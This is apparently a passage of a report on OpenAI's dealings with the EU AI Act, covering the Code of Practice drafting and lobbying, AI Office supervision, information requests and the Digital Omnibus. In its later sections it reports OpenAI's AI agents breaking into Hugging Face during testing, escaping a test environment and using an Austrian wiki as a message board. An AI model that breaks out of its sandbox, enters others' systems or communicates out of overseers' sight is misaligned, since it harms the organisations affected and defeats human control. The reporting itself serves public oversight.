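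The chairs published a first draft of the code on 14 November 2024 and received 354 written comments on it, according to the European Commission. They published two more drafts by March 2025. The Act required a finished code by 2 May, but the final version came out on 10 July. It contains 40 measures in three chapters, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament.

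In the transparency chapter, providers undertake to meet the Act's documentation duties by filling in a standard form for each model.

The copyright chapter contains five measures. Signatories must, for example, use web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. They must also respect other suitable machine-readable signals that reserve an owner's rights. Many rights-holders dislike robots.txt because it was not designed for AI training and gives them few options, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

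The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which include OpenAI and a few others. They commit to writing a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, and to reporting to the AI Office on how they have applied it to each model. OpenAI had published a similar document, its Preparedness Framework, in 2023. Much of the chapter therefore covers work that OpenAI said it was already doing voluntarily, but adds supervision.

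### Access to the drafters

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. They accused the Commission of giving large technology companies "structural advantages" in the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access* names OpenAI among the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

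About 350 other organisations had no access to those workshops. In the larger meetings they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform, where others could upvote them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression organisation, said the organisers told the groups at that point that only minor changes were still possible. The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all plenary participants, but the two groups' sources said it did not.

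Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe dedicated workshops for providers.

There was a reasonable case for such workshops, since providers know best whether a proposed test or form is workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. The developers were outnumbered, but they could talk to the chairs directly.

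The two groups also traced changes in the text. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of mandatory risks to the optional one, and the third draft moved it. Another change softened a duty to check the copyright status of third-party datasets into one to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. Specific requests came shortly before matching changes, which is better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for OpenAI's white paper. The chairs may have had other reasons too, and the US government was also pressing the Commission to relax the Code.

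The investigation documents OpenAI's access but not what it asked for. The groups quote lobby papers by Meta, Google and Microsoft, but none by OpenAI. OpenAI says that it took part in drafting the Code and that its safety practices were "instrumental" in informing it, but does not say which changes it sought.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups made a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman in June about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS had business ties to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, though the groups list none to OpenAI. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

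Providers also had an advantage because the Code was voluntary and would be worth little if the main companies refused to sign it. A civil society participant told the investigators that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

### OpenAI signs

On 11 July 2025, the day after the final text appeared, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* makes signing conditional on formal approval of the current version by the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The condition protected OpenAI against late changes to the text and had little downside for the company. On 1 August, the AI Office and the Board published their assessment that the Code was adequate.

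OpenAI devoted much of the announcement to what it wanted from Europe. "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation," it wrote, and it called for three changes of emphasis:

- **Simpler rules.** Compliance with the Code and the Act should be as simple as possible for European start-ups and smaller businesses.
- **Infrastructure.** The EU should give investors the long-term certainty they need to pay for data centres and other AI infrastructure.
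- **Competitiveness.** The EU should assess how its rules affect the adoption of AI and the supply of its "raw materials, including energy and training data".

OpenAI made the first request on behalf of small companies, but it also stands to benefit. Many of them build on its models, so lowering their compliance costs makes those models easier to sell. In the last request, which concerns copyright, OpenAI presents a dispute over authors' permission as a question of supply by calling training data a raw material, like energy.

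OpenAI linked these points to its EU Economic Blueprint, a 2025 policy paper whose message it summed up as a belief that Europe can use AI to drive growth with the right vision and execution. It also used the occasion to launch the European part of OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments. It had expressed interest in joining consortiums for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", and it offered to help governments raise funds for start-ups. It told public authorities worried about relying on an American supplier that it already offered data residency, which lets customers keep their data in the EU, and could adapt ChatGPT to local languages and cultures.

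The announcement was therefore a compliance notice, a lobbying document and a sales pitch. National governments were the audience for all three because they sit on the AI Board, shape EU law in the Council and buy software.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI among 21 companies that signed the full code, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, a decision it announced on 31 July, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, refused to sign any part of the code.

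## Supervision by the AI Office and the push to simplify the Act, 2025 to 2026

### Duties first, powers a year later

The Act's duties for general-purpose models became binding on 2 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI announced that it would sign the Code. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so for a year it depended on providers' cooperation.

In October 2025, the Dutch privacy regulator published findings on chatbots' election advice and shared them with the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows*, wrote that the findings appeared to expose early breaches of the Act's model rules. He thought they could bring scrutiny once the Commission was able to act.

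*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, lists the powers that the Commission exercises through the AI Office.

| Article | Power | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request information | Demand documents and answers from a provider |
| 92 | Evaluate models | Test a model, or have experts test it, and require access for that purpose |
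| 93 | Order measures | Make a provider comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model, even if the model breaks no rule. Before ordering measures, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. A regulation that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has set the procedure since 10 August 2026. It lets a provider see the Commission's file and reply in writing to preliminary findings.

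The AI Office supervises ChatGPT as well as the models behind it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and bans for any AI system whose provider also made the underlying model. OpenAI therefore answers to one body in Brussels for its main product, while a firm in Lyon that built its system on another company's model would mostly answer to a French authority.

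### A small office

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees in late July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). A Commission official gave Soares (2026) a slightly different count in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

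Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists.

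Until August the AI Office had no right to demand access to a model. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to KIberblick.

The American government is another constraint. After the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that he fears Washington will treat enforcement of the AI Act the same way (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). That pressure could shield OpenAI even without lobbying by the company.

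### How OpenAI says it complies

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it uses to explain its compliance with the Code's safety chapter. The document is a public summary of OpenAI's internal safety framework and also serves to meet a Californian law. Under the document, OpenAI Ireland is the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU, and the Irish company's board oversees the models' systemic risks.

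OpenAI's framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It defines three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation. A model in the lowest cyber tier gives about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the highest tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

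Before release, OpenAI runs tests to estimate whether a model has reached a new tier, then judges whether its safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable. If not, it withholds the model until they do. It records the result in a report on the model and decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

The framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company "may" ask outside experts to evaluate a model but does not promise to. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can address better by monitoring use after release. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, since testing a single model reveals little about what a network of fake accounts will do with it, but it means outsiders have no standard to hold OpenAI to.

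There is also no category for threats to fundamental rights, which the Commission's announcement lists alongside the other four risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control.

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. In the paper, the company points to its testing before release, its published safety reports and the marks it puts on synthetic content. It names the American and British AI safety institutes as partners in this work, but not the AI Office. It also says it has worked with EU and national cyber agencies since May. It asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based".

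According to OpenAI's help page for customers, images and audio from its models carry hidden marks or metadata by default, but companies that build on its models have to switch on the text watermark themselves.

### Copyright

In the July statement, OpenAI describes the Code as a shared framework for "transparency, safety, and security". The statement does not mention the Code's other chapter, on copyright, which OpenAI also signed. The omission is not evidence of a breach. OpenAI publishes the training-content summaries that the Act requires on its help page, which also has a form for complaints about its compliance with the copyright chapter.

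The omission may have more to do with the law OpenAI wants. In February 2025 the British government was consulting on a text-and-data-mining exception, which would let companies copy and analyse copyrighted works in bulk without permission. The government preferred to let rights-holders opt out. OpenAI wanted a broad exception with no opt-out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI woos UK government amid consultation on AI training and copyright*. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Response* (2025) argues that Britain could become the AI capital of Europe if it avoided policy uncertainty. Rights-holders considered even the government's version deeply unfair.

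EU law is close to the opt-out system that OpenAI opposed in Britain. The 2019 Copyright Directive allows commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, and the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting those reservations. OpenAI's British submission does not show that it asked the EU to abolish the opt-out. Its European papers have been vaguer, such as when it called training data a raw material in 2025.

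### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggested. In his reading, the office expected companies to have already worked out whether the rules applied to them, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

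More than 30 providers received requests, according to KIberblick. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said some questions concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

OpenAI may not have been among these first recipients. The requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission had been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic since at least July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers had received no request because of this dialogue. In mid-September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI had received a request.

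dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report of 9 October, said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gave the background five days later. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July 2026.

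In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, but did not name the companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI promises little on external evaluation in its framework, so its answer on that subject could be the most informative.

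The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier declined to say when it had arrived. KIberblick notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the agents' use of the wiki weeks before confirming it publicly. They may have told the Commission in the meantime, so the public dates don't show whether the report was late.

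Politicians had also complained about the July break-in. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," said Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead member on AI. On 11 September Regnier told providers it was "high time" to get their house in order and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against OpenAI under the Act.

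### Does the Act cover models under test?

OpenAI may have a legal defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of an AI model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped during development. In his view, lawmakers never envisaged such escapes.

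An unnamed Commission official conceded part of this, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the July break-in affected customers in the EU.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording of the exemption. Article 2(8) depends on how close a model is to release, and it contains no rule that the exemption lapses when somebody is harmed. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

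Article 55 gives the Commission better support. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. This duty would be odd if the Commission had no authority over anything that happened before release. A defender of the exemption could reply that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, and that the provider must then review how it developed the model.

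The answer may depend on which models were involved. The Next Web reported that one of the two models in the July break-in was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it would struggle to claim an exemption for testing before release. The lawyers who spoke to Euronews assumed that the models had not yet reached the EU market.

The AI Office can probably avoid the question for now, because OpenAI has other models on sale in the EU and the office may ask how the company secures and monitors those, whatever the status of the ones that escaped. A fine for the break-in itself would be much easier to challenge in court.

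OpenAI's own framework applies mostly to models it has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round the company's oversight. An agent that breaks out of its test environment could arguably qualify, so OpenAI may have voluntarily committed to more responsibility than the Act clearly imposes.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, while the AI Office prepared to enforce the AI Act, the Commission proposed simplifying it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. OpenAI had already called for simpler AI rules in its first EU Economic Blueprint that year. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* quotes OpenAI's complaint about a strategy that "nurtures AI growth in some areas while hindering adoption in others".

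OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0*, published in January 2026, is mostly about getting Europeans to use AI more. In a short passage on regulation, OpenAI calls simplification efforts like the Omnibus "essential" and says that new laws should "meet a high bar". It also welcomes the Commission's steps to ease compliance timelines "for local players", although the Omnibus delay also applied to non-European companies and OpenAI had its own interest in it.

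OpenAI made two specific requests on regulation. It asked for a one-year project to align definitions, classifications and thresholds across EU digital laws, but did not say which thresholds should change or in which direction. It also asked for countries to recognise each other's AI safety tests. OpenAI already works with the American and British institutes, so this could spare it from repeating tests in Europe.

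The Blueprint does not call for a pause in the Act. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called for one in February on the grounds that standards and guidance were missing and that the approaching deadline was distorting the debate. That demand should not be attributed to OpenAI. On child safety, OpenAI even asked policymakers to require providers to demonstrate effective tools against child sexual abuse material, though without compulsory identity checks for users.

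The Commission had proposed to delay the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on when standards were ready. The adopted amendments instead set fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026.

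Most of the direct relief went to companies like the Lyon firm, which gained 16 months to make its recruitment tool meet the high-risk rules. OpenAI benefits indirectly, because customers can build on its models for longer without the costs of meeting those rules. But OpenAI's duties as a model provider stayed in place, and the AI Office received its powers over such providers on schedule.

### Privacy, platform and competition matters

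Italy's data protection authority lifted its 2023 block on ChatGPT after about a month. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, and the company said it would appeal. A taskforce of European privacy regulators reported in May 2024 that warning users about unreliable answers was not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule. The Austrian privacy group noyb has based complaints on the same rule, including one in 2025 on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer.

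OpenAI could face further duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because of ChatGPT's search function. The Commission can designate search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users as very large, and these must assess their risks and be audited every year. OpenAI reported about 120 million users for the six months to September 2025.

Bertuzzi expects some of the most advanced new models to reach European users a few weeks later than users elsewhere, while companies finish their compliance work.

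In competition policy, OpenAI wants the Commission to intervene more. In 2025 it asked Ribera's office for curbs on lock-in, which would make it easier for the company to reach people through the platforms of Google, Microsoft and Apple.
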